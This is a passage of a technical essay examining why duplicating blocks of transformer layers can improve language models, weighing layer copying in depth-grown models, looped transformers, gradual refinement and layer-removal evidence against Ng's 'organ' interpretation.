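Models from different labs might also resemble each other because the labs build them in similar ways. If copied layers produced Ng's patterns, as doctorpangloss guesses, the developer would have trained a shallower model, copied some of its layers to make a deeper one, and continued training. The finished stack would still contain near-repeats. When Ng runs a block twice, he would be adding another repeat to a sequence that already has some, and the edges in his map would mark where the copied layers begin and end.

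Some developers build deep models by copying layers from a shallower one. Researchers call this depth growth, stacking or depth up-scaling, and developers use it mainly because training takes less compute while the model is still shallow.

### How developers grow a model

The best-known example is SOLAR 10.7B, a language model from the Korean company Upstage. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, started with the weights of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They made two copies of the model, removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, and joined what was left:

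```
copy 1:    layers 0 to 23
copy 2:    layers 8 to 31
SOLAR:     0 → 1 → ... → 23 → 8 → 9 → ... → 31      (48 layers)
```

Layers 8 to 23 now occur twice. Each of the 48 layers has its own weights, so further training changes them separately.

Before any further training, the enlarged model has exactly the forward pass that Ng would get by duplicating the block [8, 24) in Mistral 7B. That cell in his heatmap would show a drop in performance, because Kim and colleagues report that the enlarged model initially did worse than the original. It recovered quickly once they continued training.

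The first eight and last eight layers of Mistral occur only once in SOLAR, so Ng was wrong to write in the thread that SOLAR's makers had duplicated the whole stack, including input-processing organs that should exist only once. Kim and colleagues left out the second copies of these layers to reduce the mismatch at the join, where layer 23 feeds into layer 8. That is a jump back of 15 layers, compared with 31 if they had repeated the whole stack.

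Other developers have also built models by copying layers. *XMainframe* (2024) describes using SOLAR's recipe to turn DeepSeek-Coder 7B into a model for old mainframe software. LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, did begin with a copy of the whole stack. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the team trained 14 layers on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies of them, and continued training with all 28.

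| Model | Layers before | Layers after | Layers that occur twice | Distance between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 32 | 48 | 8 to 23 | 16 |
| XMainframe | 30 | 48 | 6 to 23 | 18 |
| LongCat-Flash | 14 | 28 | all | 14 |

Copies can also sit next to their originals. *LESA* (2025) calls this interpolation and cites LLaMA Pro, which copies only a few selected layers, as an example. LLaMA Pro places the new layers at regular intervals, sets some of their initial weights to zero, and trains only the new layers (*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, 2025).

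### What copying would leave behind

Take a made-up model with six layers, A to F, and copy C and D once:

```
layer number:    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
weights:         A  B  C  D  C  D  E  F
```

In a weight-similarity heatmap, each cell shows how alike the weights of two layers are. If the original six layers have nothing in common, the heatmap looks like this right after copying:

```
       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
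  0    1  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
  1    0  1  0  0  0  0  0  0
  2    0  0  1  0  1  0  0  0
  3    0  0  0  1  0  1  0  0
  4    0  0  1  0  1  0  0  0
  5    0  0  0  1  0  1  0  0
  6    0  0  0  0  0  0  1  0
  7    0  0  0  0  0  0  0  1
```

A short stripe appears two places from the diagonal because the copied block has two layers. A block of k layers, copied once and placed directly after the original, gives a stripe k places from the diagonal.

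Further training makes the stripe fade. Let w be the weights that two copies share at the start, and suppose that training adds an unrelated change to each copy, r times as long as w and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity of the two layers is then

```
cosine = |w|² / (|w|² + r²|w|²) = 1 / (1 + r²)
```

| Length of the change relative to w | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
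| 3 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |

Even the last value would be easy to detect. A layer of Qwen2-72B has nearly 900 million weights, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many entries is typically about 0.00003. Real layers are probably a little more similar than random vectors, but the stripe would still stand out if cells at other distances from the diagonal were darker.

In practice, copied layers can stay much more alike than this calculation suggests. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, grew language models by repeatedly copying a block of layers. At the end of training, the copies still had very high cosine similarity. Perhaps the copies receive similar updates during training, which would keep them alike. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse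 of Depth?*, also found clear similarity between the blocks of grown models. In a model trained at full depth from the start, all the similarities were close to zero.

Copying also makes a precise prediction about duplication maps. In the made-up model, duplicating any of three different blocks gives the same sequence of weights:

```
[2, 4) duplicated:    A B C D | C D | C D E F
[3, 5) duplicated:    A B C D C | D C | D E F
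[4, 6) duplicated:    A B C D C D | C D | E F
```

Right after copying, these three cells must therefore have identical scores. They form a line parallel to the diagonal of the map, because the blocks have the same length and different starting points. Duplicating one layer or three breaks the alternation of C and D, so a model adapted to that alternation might do worse. Copying could produce something like Ng's observation that only whole blocks help, but the length of the block would matter more than its position.

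Ng's results don't appear to match this prediction. The blocks in GLM-4.7's arithmetic patch share a starting layer but differ in length. The best blocks from his retest of Qwen3.5-27B also differ in length and have only layer 33 in common. He could easily check the prediction properly with his existing maps by averaging the change in score over all blocks of each length. A spike at one length across many starting layers would suggest copying.

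### Similarity heatmaps and copied weights

Similar hidden states are poor evidence for copied weights. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so two layers with identical weights receive different inputs and can process them differently. Saunshi and colleagues showed this with ALBERT, an older language model whose layers all share one set of weights. For every pair of layers, they measured how much the most active 1% of feed-forward neurons overlapped. The middle layers were the most alike, while the first and last layers differed from the rest.

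ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so a heatmap of its weight similarity would be uniformly bright. Its distinct beginning, middle and end come entirely from applying those weights to a changing hidden state. This complicates the views of both doctorpangloss and Ng, because it shows that a familiar depth pattern can appear without any difference between the layers' weights, let alone separate organs.

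Copied layers might still leave traces in hidden states. Kapl and colleagues grew models with a block size of four. In each middle block, the relative size of the attention output rose from the first layer to the last, then dropped at the start of the next block. Since large updates can create borders in a similarity heatmap, we might expect faint borders at regular intervals. Irregular borders would be harder to attribute to copying.

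### Why copying doesn't explain differences between tasks

The weights are the same for every question. If copying caused the edges in Ng's maps, those edges should be in the same places for arithmetic questions and emotion questions, and only the size of the gain should vary.

The gain could vary a lot between tasks, though. Saunshi and colleagues grew a model with 8 billion weights and 72 layers, and compared it with an ordinary model of the same size. The grown model scored 43.1% on maths word problems, against 34.9% for the ordinary model, but on factual questions answered from memory it scored 21.8%, against 21.1%. If repetition helps reasoning more than recall, a duplication map for reasoning could show a bright patch where the map for recall shows almost nothing, and the two maps would seem to have different boundaries.

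Copied layers can also specialise later. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *UpLoop* that the copied layers in their models took on different functions. If that specialisation produced the differences between Ng's maps, it would be compatible with his claim that organs form in training, with the copies only as a starting point.

### Repeating blocks in grown models

The most relevant experiments are in Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*. They had trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion weights on about 400 billion tokens. One, the baseline, had all 24 layers from the start. The grown models began with only four and gained four more at a time, in the middle of the stack:

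| Layers | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps, rounded | 8,100 | 16,200 | 24,300 | 32,400 | 40,500 | 48,600 |

After that, all the models trained for another 30,000 steps. Each growth step added exact copies of layers, along with the training algorithm's records for each weight, and the copies then trained independently.

MIDAS, the method of Saunshi and colleagues, divides the model into blocks of four layers and copies the middle block. LIDAS, the method of Kapl and colleagues, copies the four layers around the exact middle, which may come from two neighbouring blocks. In both versions, every layer in the finished model descends from one of the original four, and layers with the same ancestor are 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 places apart.

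Both grown models were better than the baseline at reasoning, although they took only about 80% as much computation to train. The table's final column shows the average score on five artificial tasks, such as repeating a list of words or working out the value of c from "a=3, b=8, c=a". Guessing would score about 16%.

| Model | Separate layers | Layers run | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning tasks |
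|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 24 | 18.60 | 13.61 | 34.62 |
| MIDAS | 24 | 24 | 18.43 | 15.91 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 19.07 | 18.18 | 48.02 |
| 4 layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 15.10 | 3.35 | 33.84 |
| 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 15.31 | 3.32 | 41.22 |
| middle 4 of 12 layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 17.00 | 6.91 | 39.88 |

The researchers then repeated blocks of four layers in the finished models, as Ng does, without further training. In the grown models, repeating a block in the middle as much as doubled accuracy on one of the copying tasks. The first extra pass brought most of the gain, a second usually gave the highest accuracy, and more passes often lowered it. Gains on some of the other tasks were smaller. The baseline usually gained much less or nothing.

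This is good evidence that copying makes a model more receptive to duplication. The models had the same architecture and training text, so the difference very likely comes from how they grew. But the researchers repeated only blocks of four layers, so we can't tell whether the grown models need a whole block. If repeating three layers works just as well, the gain has little to do with the copied blocks.

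Duplication helped Ng's models, but that doesn't show that they contain copied layers, because the baseline was a small model and the tasks were artificial. Copied layers are evidently not necessary for a gain, since Eyal and colleagues also found gains in Pythia, although from repeating early layers. Pythia had its full depth from the start of training, which anyone can check because its developers published its weights from the first training step.

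Where a repeat helped most didn't depend on copying either. In another experiment, Kapl and colleagues gave the last 30,000 training steps more mathematics and, in some runs, ran one middle block twice throughout that phase. They then tested the models on GSM8K:

| Block run twice | Baseline | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.61% | 13.34% |
| layers 8 to 11 | 12.59% | 17.36% |
| layers 12 to 15 | 11.75% | 15.47% |

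The baseline has no copied layers, yet layers 8 to 11 were the better choice in both models. Copying seems to have made the gain larger without determining where it occurred. However, these models had been trained with the repetition, so the result may not apply to finished models like Ng's.

### Swapping layers in grown models

In their 2025 paper, Kapl and colleagues also swapped neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight layers. Swapping single layers did little harm to either the baseline or the grown models, except near the input. As the groups got larger, the baseline's accuracy soon collapsed, while the grown models lost relatively little with groups of up to four layers. The grown models still did better than guessing when two groups of eight middle layers were swapped.

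The researchers conclude that grown models develop interchangeable blocks. These blocks are near-copies, so swapping two of them hardly changes the model, and if they were still identical, swapping them would change nothing. The result mostly confirms that layers in matching positions do similar work, not that the blocks are organs.

The order of layers within a block matters. Reversing four consecutive layers damaged the grown models much more than swapping pairs did, and the damage was greatest when the four layers came from two neighbouring blocks. The layers in a block also play different roles. For instance, the third layer of each middle block directly uses the output of almost all earlier layers. Skipping the second layer usually has the largest effect on the third.

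These blocks resemble Ng's recipes more closely than anything in his own maps does, because each has ordered steps. But the researchers chose the block size, and the model then repeats much the same recipe several times. None of these experiments tested whether different blocks serve different tasks, such as arithmetic. The blocks would fail the requirement that nobody built an organ in, and there is no evidence that they are selective.

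### Models that repeat layers by design

In a looped model the repeats are exact, because the same weights run several times in both training and use. The looped models in the last three rows of the first results table for Kapl and colleagues have 12 separate layers. They beat the 24-layer baseline on the reasoning tasks but not on maths word problems or questions from memory. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) similarly found that looped models do well at reasoning for their number of weights, but left open why they do.

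Looped models don't benefit the most from extra passes, as they should if near-repeats were enough to make another repeat useful. Kapl and colleagues found that their model with a looped middle gained nothing from running the loop more often than in training, although it deteriorated less than the baseline. Citing the work on Ouro, a family of looped language models, they also note that models trained with a fixed number of passes often get worse with more. Training with a varying number of passes may help. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model that way, and more passes helped it make better use of examples in the prompt.

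Repeated weights probably make a model tolerate an extra pass, but they don't guarantee an improvement. The grown models may have gained more because their copies had drifted apart and could each contribute something slightly different, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of looping in models with up to 1 billion weights and up to 32 passes. A moderate number of passes improved predictions in every design, but the gains shrank with more passes, and with very many the models got worse or training became unstable. Looping the whole stack generally gave the best model for a given number of weights. When computation was scarce, looping only the middle third and running the first and last thirds once worked better.

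The results on computation support Ng's suggestion on Hacker News that looping an entire model would be inefficient. But looping the whole model works well when it is trained that way, so the layers at the ends aren't inherently unsuitable for a second pass. The harm Ng sees at the ends of his maps probably comes from what those layers learned in training without loops.

Liang and colleagues combined the two methods by growing models from a quarter of their final depth and then looping a middle block for the last part of training. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, used exactly as much text and computation as an ordinary model of the same size. It averaged 27.52 over 22 tasks, against 22.99 for the ordinary model. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 91.1% on a variable-assignment task but fell from 22.2% to 20.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. As in the other grown and looped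 models, the gains were greater in reasoning than in recall.

### Whether Ng's models contain copied layers

There seems to be no public evidence that Qwen2-72B, Qwen3.5-27B, GLM-4.7 or Meta's Llama-3-70B was enlarged by copying layers. No one appears to have published a comparison of their layers' weights either. A developer might not mention copying layers, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence against it.

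Ng replied that models from all the big labs show similar patterns, but the labs could all have copied layers, especially since growing a model this way saves computation and can improve reasoning. However, the copies are 16 layers apart in SOLAR, 18 in XMainframe and 14 in LongCat-Flash. If several labs had copied layers in different ways, their duplication maps should differ too. The more closely the maps agree, the less likely it is that copying explains them, unless the labs used the same recipe.

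Comparing the weights would settle most of this, and it requires no test questions. For each type of weight matrix, such as the first matrix of the feed-forward network, one would calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of layers (3,160 pairs in an 80-layer model). One would then average the values for each distance between layers and look for a distance with unusually high similarity. Copying leaves the neurons in the same order, so one can compare the matrices directly. Each type of matrix needs a separate comparison because a developer may have set some of them to zero when adding the layers, as in LLaMA Pro.

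SOLAR would show whether the method can detect copying after long training, since its copied layers should produce a stripe 16 places from the diagonal. Pythia would show how similar a model's layers become without copying. If Qwen2-72B looked like Pythia, copying probably couldn't explain its map, unless the layers were copied so early that training had erased almost all trace of it. A clear stripe in Qwen2-72B would confirm that the developers had copied layers, but one would still have to check whether those layers line up with the edges in Ng's map.

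Comparing a duplication map of LIDAS with one of its baseline would be the best way to find out what copying does to such a map. With 24 layers, each model has only 300 possible blocks. Edges that appear only in LIDAS would result from growth. If both maps had the same edges, copying couldn't be the cause, and if those edges also differed between tasks, Ng's interpretation would be more plausible.

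## The explanation from compatible layers and gradual refinement

Kapl and colleagues' baseline model had no copied layers, yet it did better at maths when trained with layers 8 to 11 running twice. Copying therefore can't be the whole explanation. The main remaining alternative to organs is that middle layers make small changes to a representation they all share, so each can work with the others' output. If each change also slightly improves the model's estimate of the answer, running some layers again could improve it further.

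Compatibility between layers would explain why a model still works after some layers are duplicated, and where duplication starts to break it. The second idea, gradual refinement, would be needed to explain why scores go up, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### How poor compatibility could create an edge

Duplicating the block [i, j) disturbs the model at the loop junction and at the exit, where layer j receives the block's second update on top of its normal input. In *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, Nicolini considers the junction the dangerous point. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* emphasises the exit, because the later layers were trained on the output of a single pass.

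Either problem could make blocks of medium length look best, even if the layers don't form a unit. As a made-up example, suppose every repeated layer adds 1 point to the score, but the mismatch costs 0.07 points times the square of the block's length:

| Layers repeated | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +2.4 |
| 7 | +3.6 |
| 10 | +3.0 |
| 14 | +0.3 |
| 16 | −1.9 |

Ng reported that duplicating a block of seven layers works best and that much longer blocks do harm. But the change depends only on the block's length, so a duplication map would show a band parallel to the diagonal. Sharper edges would appear wherever a single layer changes the hidden state a lot. The first and last layers probably do this when they convert tokens into internal form and back.

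Westerhoff and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. They compare their duplication map of Qwen3-8B with a heatmap that shows how similar the layers' next-token probabilities are. The heatmap has a sharp border at layer 6, where the duplication map has its early boundary. Both maps also change at layer 25. The layers after it resemble one another, and skipping some of them has little effect on accuracy.

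This is close to the comparison that ibestvina asked about on Hacker News, and the two maps agree on the largest boundaries. However, the best block to repeat, layers 18 to 22, starts and ends well inside the middle region. Compatibility seems to determine where repetition is tolerable, but not which block helps most. The researchers call the result correlational, and it covers only one model and one benchmark.

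This explanation fits Ng's arithmetic map for Qwen2-72B less well, because long blocks can help there even if they start at layer 0. A block from layer 0 to layer 49 would feed a hidden state from the middle of the stack into a layer that normally receives embeddings, which should be one of the worst possible junctions. Perhaps such mismatches harm larger models less, or perhaps Ng's partial credit for rough answers hides some of the damage.

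### The origins of the refinement view

The idea that residual layers work fairly independently dates from 2016, when, as Nicolini recounts, Veit and colleagues described residual networks as ensembles of many paths. Information can go through each layer or around it, so a model with 3 layers has 8 paths and one with 80 layers has 2^80. Many of these paths skip some layers.

Nicolini argues that duplicating seven layers gives the model more room to reason because it multiplies the number of paths by 2^7, or 128. But the number of paths grows by the same factor whichever seven layers are duplicated, so it can't explain why duplicating some blocks helps and duplicating others doesn't.

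Better support for refinement comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final conversion step to hidden states from earlier layers. According to the summary in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026), intermediate hidden states already contain rough predictions of the next token, and later layers typically sharpen these predictions instead of replacing them. This raises the question of whether a few more layer passes would sharpen them further.

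Some researchers also infer refinement from similar hidden states. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that, in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, the average CKA was 0.808 among the first five layers and 0.998 among the last seven. The paper concludes that the later layers already behave like repeated refinement and could be replaced by one shared block. That may be true, but a few very large components of the hidden states could also produce such a high CKA.

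### Plain repetition and gentler versions

Lys and colleagues tested the refinement idea on trained models. They first ran each possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times and measured accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Every version did worse than the unmodified model, and some did little better than guessing. This doesn't contradict Ng's results, because he runs a block only twice, but it shows that plain repetition can become harmful by the third pass.

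The researchers blame a shift in the hidden states, which they limit by mixing the state after each extra pass with earlier ones. The simplest version averages all these states, including the one from the normal forward pass. If the first and second passes each add S to a state x, plain repetition gives x + 2S, while averaging x + S and x + 2S gives x + 1.5S.

With this method, repeating layers 10 to 13 worked best in Gemma 2 2B. The best blocks in the other two models were also 40% to 60% of the way through the stack. Lys and colleagues chose the blocks using WinoGrande and kept them for the other benchmarks. As a control, they replaced the change caused by the extra passes with random noise of the same size.

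| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Averaged repetition | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | WinoGrande | 68.75 | 69.53 | 68.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 25.02 | 26.00 | 24.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 53.93 | 54.49 | 53.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WinoGrande | 77.35 | 77.43 | 77.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 68.46 | 68.52 | 68.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 72.17 | 72.42 | 72.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | WinoGrande | 76.16 | 76.64 | 75.93 |
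| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 34.50 | 33.95 | 33.74 |

These gains are tiny. The largest in the study was 1.36 points, for Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K with a slightly different way of mixing the states, and only that gain exceeded its margin of error. Most of the differences for the Gemma models are positive, which would be somewhat surprising if the extra passes did nothing. Llama 3 improved less consistently. The researchers suspect this is because Gemma 2 rescales both the input and the output of each part of a layer, while Llama 3 rescales only the input.

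The noise control gives some evidence against another possible explanation, that duplication improves scores by disrupting something harmful, such as a behavior learned late in training. Random disturbances of the same size usually lowered scores slightly and almost never raised them. A repeated block could still disrupt a particular mechanism that random noise would miss. The noise also never lowered scores by more than 0.76 points, so the extra passes can't have moved the hidden states very far in any direction that matters.

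*Training-Free Looped Transformers* uses an even gentler method. It treats each pass through a block as one large step and replaces it with several smaller ones. If S(x) is what the block adds to a hidden state x, the options are:

```
normal:             x + S(x)
duplicated:         x + S(x) + S(x + S(x))
two half steps:     x + ½S(x) + ½S(x + ½S(x))
```

If the block added the same update S to every input, duplicating it would give x + 2S, but two half steps would give x + S, the normal result. Any gain from half steps must therefore come from the update changing between the two steps. Such a gain isn't evidence for Nicolini's explanation of Ng's results, that doubling an update helps.

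The largest reported gain was 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. The researchers claim they didn't tune the method for individual benchmarks, but an appendix lists the best configuration found for each one, and the blocks sometimes differ between benchmarks for the same model. The gains are therefore probably somewhat inflated. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers fixed the block in advance. Accuracy rose by 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA and by less on several other tests, but fell by 1.51 points on the hardest version of GPQA.

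The paper's evidence on plain repetition, the method Ng uses, is confusing. Running a block of Qwen3-0.6B four times lowered average accuracy by 10.21 points, and running one in Qwen3-1.7B six times lowered it by 17.71. For two passes in Qwen3-1.7B, one table lists a gain of 0.51 points, although the paper says elsewhere that accuracy falls steadily with more passes. The gain may be a mistake, since the gentler method gained the same amount. When the researchers made two full steps and rescaled the hidden state to a fixed length, accuracy was still 3.3 points below that of the unmodified model, so the hidden state's excessive length can't be the only problem with plain repetition.

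The same model also provides a useful test of block length. All of these results use two half steps:

| Layers repeated | Number of layers | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | +0.18 |
| 13 to 14 | 2 | +0.06 |
| 13 to 15 | 3 | +0.21 |
| 12 to 15 | 4 | +0.55 |
| 11 to 16 | 6 | −0.82 |
| 8 to 19 | 12 | −0.63 |
| all | 28 | −27.73 |

The length of the repeated block seems to matter more than its exact position, as the compatibility explanation predicts. Repeating layers 12 to 15 helped more than repeating shorter blocks, and repeating longer ones did harm, which could suggest an organ in those layers. But repeating layers 7 to 10, which don't overlap with them, also gained 0.92 points on the same tests. In Qwen3-0.6B, six different four-layer blocks helped, with starting points ranging from layer 3 to layer 14. These differences are small, though, and repeating layers 7 to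 10 lowered the score on a larger benchmark by 1.38 points.

### Ng's arguments about language and recipes

In the third part of his series, Ng argues that the layers worth repeating are those where the representation no longer depends on the input's language. Nicolini takes this to mean that the middle layers' inputs and outputs are unusually compatible. The argument fits stages better than organs, because these layers aren't selective for any particular language.

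Comparing Chinese and English at a single layer also can't establish that a block is repeatable, because a repeatable block's output has to resemble its own input. A representation can be the same for both languages at every layer and still change a lot from one layer to the next, in which case layer 40 might be unable to use the output of layer 50.

Ng's main argument against gradual refinement, the recipe analogy, is weaker now that single layers have brought clear gains in Qwen3-4B, Pythia and his own retest of Qwen3.5-27B.

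Even where repeating a single layer fails, the failure isn't good evidence against refinement. For example, a hypothetical two-layer model might work toward a solution of the equations 2a + b = 8 and a + 2b = 10. Layer P adjusts a to satisfy the first equation, and layer Q adjusts b to satisfy the second. Both numbers start at 0, and the correct solution is a = 2 and b = 4.

```
P → Q:              a = 4      b = 3
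P → P → Q:          a = 4      b = 3
P → Q → Q:          a = 4      b = 3
P → Q → P → Q:      a = 2.5    b = 3.75
```

Repeating either layer alone does nothing, because its equation already holds. Repeating the two together brings the answer much closer to the solution. Ordinary step-by-step refinement thus produces exactly the pattern that Ng attributes to a recipe.

A better test of the recipe analogy is to run each layer twice before moving on to the next, which should lower accuracy if the layers work like steps in a recipe. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* found that this made little difference in layers 12 to 15 of Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy was 55.60% without repetition, 56.11% when the whole block ran twice and 56.35% when each layer ran twice. On the larger benchmark, repeating each layer was about half a point worse than repeating the block. This is evidence against that model's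 layers following a strict recipe, although half steps might make the order matter less than full repeats would.

Nicolini argues mathematically that repeating a single layer fails because doubling its update pushes the hidden state away from what the later layers were trained to process, while doubling a whole block's update repeats a complete piece of reasoning. But a block usually pushes the hidden state further than a single layer does. If seven layers each add an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the total has a length of about 2.6. If one extra update is enough to disrupt the later layers, seven should disrupt them more.

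### Nicolini's proposed tests

Nicolini also proposes several measurements that could show whether duplication works as he thinks. They don't require test questions with right answers, so they avoid some of the problems with Ng's small tests. No published study seems to have made these measurements on a finished model like Ng's, but several studies have measured something similar.

One test compares the update a block adds on its first pass, S, with the update it adds on its second, S'. Nicolini predicts that the two will have about the same length and direction in blocks that are worth repeating. In blocks that are harmful to repeat, the second update should be shorter, longer or point in a different direction. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) defines similar measures, but for a model trained to loop, in which each pass after the first also receives the hidden state of the preceding token.

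This test could reject blocks that do refine the answer, because it measures whether duplication doubles an update, while refinement often requires a smaller correction. In the example with two equations, the first pass changes (a, b) by (4, 3) and the second by (−1.5, 0.75). The second change is a third as long, and the cosine between the two is −0.45, so it partly reverses the first. This would be a bad block by Nicolini's criterion, even though the second pass brings the answer closer to the solution.

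Another test measures the mismatch at the loop junction by comparing the hidden states that layer i receives in normal runs with those it receives from the end of the block. Some directions in the residual stream vary much more than others, so a simple difference between averages isn't enough. Nicolini suggests distances that account for this variation, or statistics that compare the two whole distributions. He predicts a small mismatch for useful blocks and a large one for blocks that include the layers near either end. The matching borders in Qwen3-8B give some support to this, but Westerhoff and colleagues compared next-token predictions, not the inputs that a particular layer can handle.

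The last of the three tests is for stability. If a block greatly amplifies a small disturbance in its input, running the block again could amplify it further. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. Its largest singular value is the most a small disturbance can be multiplied by in one pass, and its spectral radius determines whether disturbances eventually grow or fade over many passes.

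The two can differ a lot. Suppose one pass turns a disturbance (u, v) into (0.5u + 5v, 0.5v). The spectral radius is 0.5, so every disturbance eventually fades. But the first pass turns (0, 1) into (5, 0.5), which is about five times as large. With just one extra pass, as in Ng's models, this initial growth matters more than the eventual decay, so Nicolini is right to suggest measuring singular values.

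Models trained to loop show this combination. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) found a spectral radius below 1 in every model that settled on a stable state while solving Sudoku puzzles. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) found a spectral radius below 1 and a largest singular value above 1 in one type of looped model. Unlike Ng's, these models learned to be stable under repetition. The evidence for finished models is only indirect. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* tested a method that works well when repeated passes bring hidden states closer together. The method lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the blocks probably don't have that property.

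The junction test would be particularly useful for the arithmetic patch in GLM-4.7, which starts abruptly at layer 35. If compatibility explains that edge, layer 35 should handle output from the end of the block much better than layer 34 does. In that case, layer 34 probably makes a large update, which would appear as a border in a similarity heatmap of the unmodified model. If there is no such border and the mismatch is about the same for both layers, compatibility explains the edge poorly, and an organ becomes more plausible.

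## What removing layers shows

Removing one of a model's first layers damages everything, and a few isolated layers further in matter a lot for some tasks, especially mathematics. The published plots of score against removed layer mostly differ from what functional organs would produce. If layers 35 to 42 formed an organ for arithmetic, removing any one of the eight should ruin the model's arithmetic and leave most other tasks alone. The plot for arithmetic would then have a trough eight layers wide, and the plot for factual questions would be flat there.

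### Ways of removing a layer

Layer l normally receives x_l and adds F_l(x_l). Researchers have several ways of taking that contribution away or moving it:

```
normal:              x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)
skipped or zeroed:   x_(l+1) = x_l
mean-ablated:        x_(l+1) = x_l + (average of F_l over many inputs)
swapped:             layer l+1 runs first, then layer l
```

Skipping a layer is equivalent to setting its output to zero. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it replaces the output with its average. Suppose a layer adds the same vector of length 20 to every token, plus a vector of length 2 that depends on the text. Zeroing removes both. Later layers have always received the constant vector and may fail without it, even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant vector, so a layer can look essential under zeroing and nearly useless under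 mean ablation. Most studies of whole layers skip or zero them, which may exaggerate how much some layers do.

Swapping two layers keeps both and changes only their order. If neither layer's update depended on the other's output, swapping them would not change the result, because their updates would add up to the same total in either order.

Researchers can also replace a layer instead of removing it. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the weights of each layer in a small 30-layer model with the average of its two neighbours' weights. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 63,419% for layer 11 but only 6.3% for layer 12. Wietrzykowski then multiplied the weights of nine seemingly redundant layers by 0.9, all at once, which left perplexity at 27, not far above its starting value. Multiplying them by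 zero raised it to 15.5 million. A layer that seems redundant under one kind of replacement may therefore matter under another, although changing nine layers at once must account for part of the difference.

This is weak evidence, because perplexity was measured on only ten sentences and some of the figures are inconsistent. The paper lists the first and last layers as redundant, with a change of 0.0%, but each has only one neighbour, so the averaging presumably never took place. It also describes "anti-layers" whose disruption improves the model. Adding noise to layer 17 gave a perplexity of 18.5, below the stated starting value of 22.6, but most of the percentages for the nine-layer changes only match a starting value of about 18.1, which would mean the noise made the model slightly worse.

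A model's tolerance for missing layers also depends on its training. In *SkipPipe*, Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy (2025) trained language models so that each batch of text skipped some groups of neighbouring layers. When they later ran half the model, perplexity was only 7% worse. They never skipped the first group, because leaving it out had slowed learning in a small trial. Swapping two neighbouring groups made almost no difference to learning.

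### The four-stage hypothesis

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined the pattern in more detail in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

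Lad and colleagues removed each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top choices for the next token. That range presumably excludes removal of the first layer, which was catastrophic in every model. Without that layer, the predictions spread over many tokens instead of concentrating on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models. The researchers regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which puts tokens into the form the later layers use.

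In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than removing one. To find out why, the researchers looked at what swapped layers add to the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of the stack, a feed-forward network moved one place earlier tended to add something similar to what the one it replaced would have added, as expected under gradual refinement. In the second half, the feed-forward networks kept adding their usual updates, which were nearly at right angles to their neighbours' updates. This looks more like specialisation, but of single layers rather than blocks.

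From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joins tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | up to the midpoint | works out meanings in context |
| Prediction ensembling | from the midpoint | turns meanings into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | removes leftover features and unlikely candidates |

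Besides the damage from removal, the evidence for detokenization is that attention in early layers goes mostly to the nearest few tokens. One attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first pieces of a split word, such as "shenanigans", to its last piece.

For feature engineering, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state, to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked near the middle of the stack, where the best probes seem to have been right only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions at that depth, so the model seems to compute something about the word's meaning before its next-token prediction becomes more certain.

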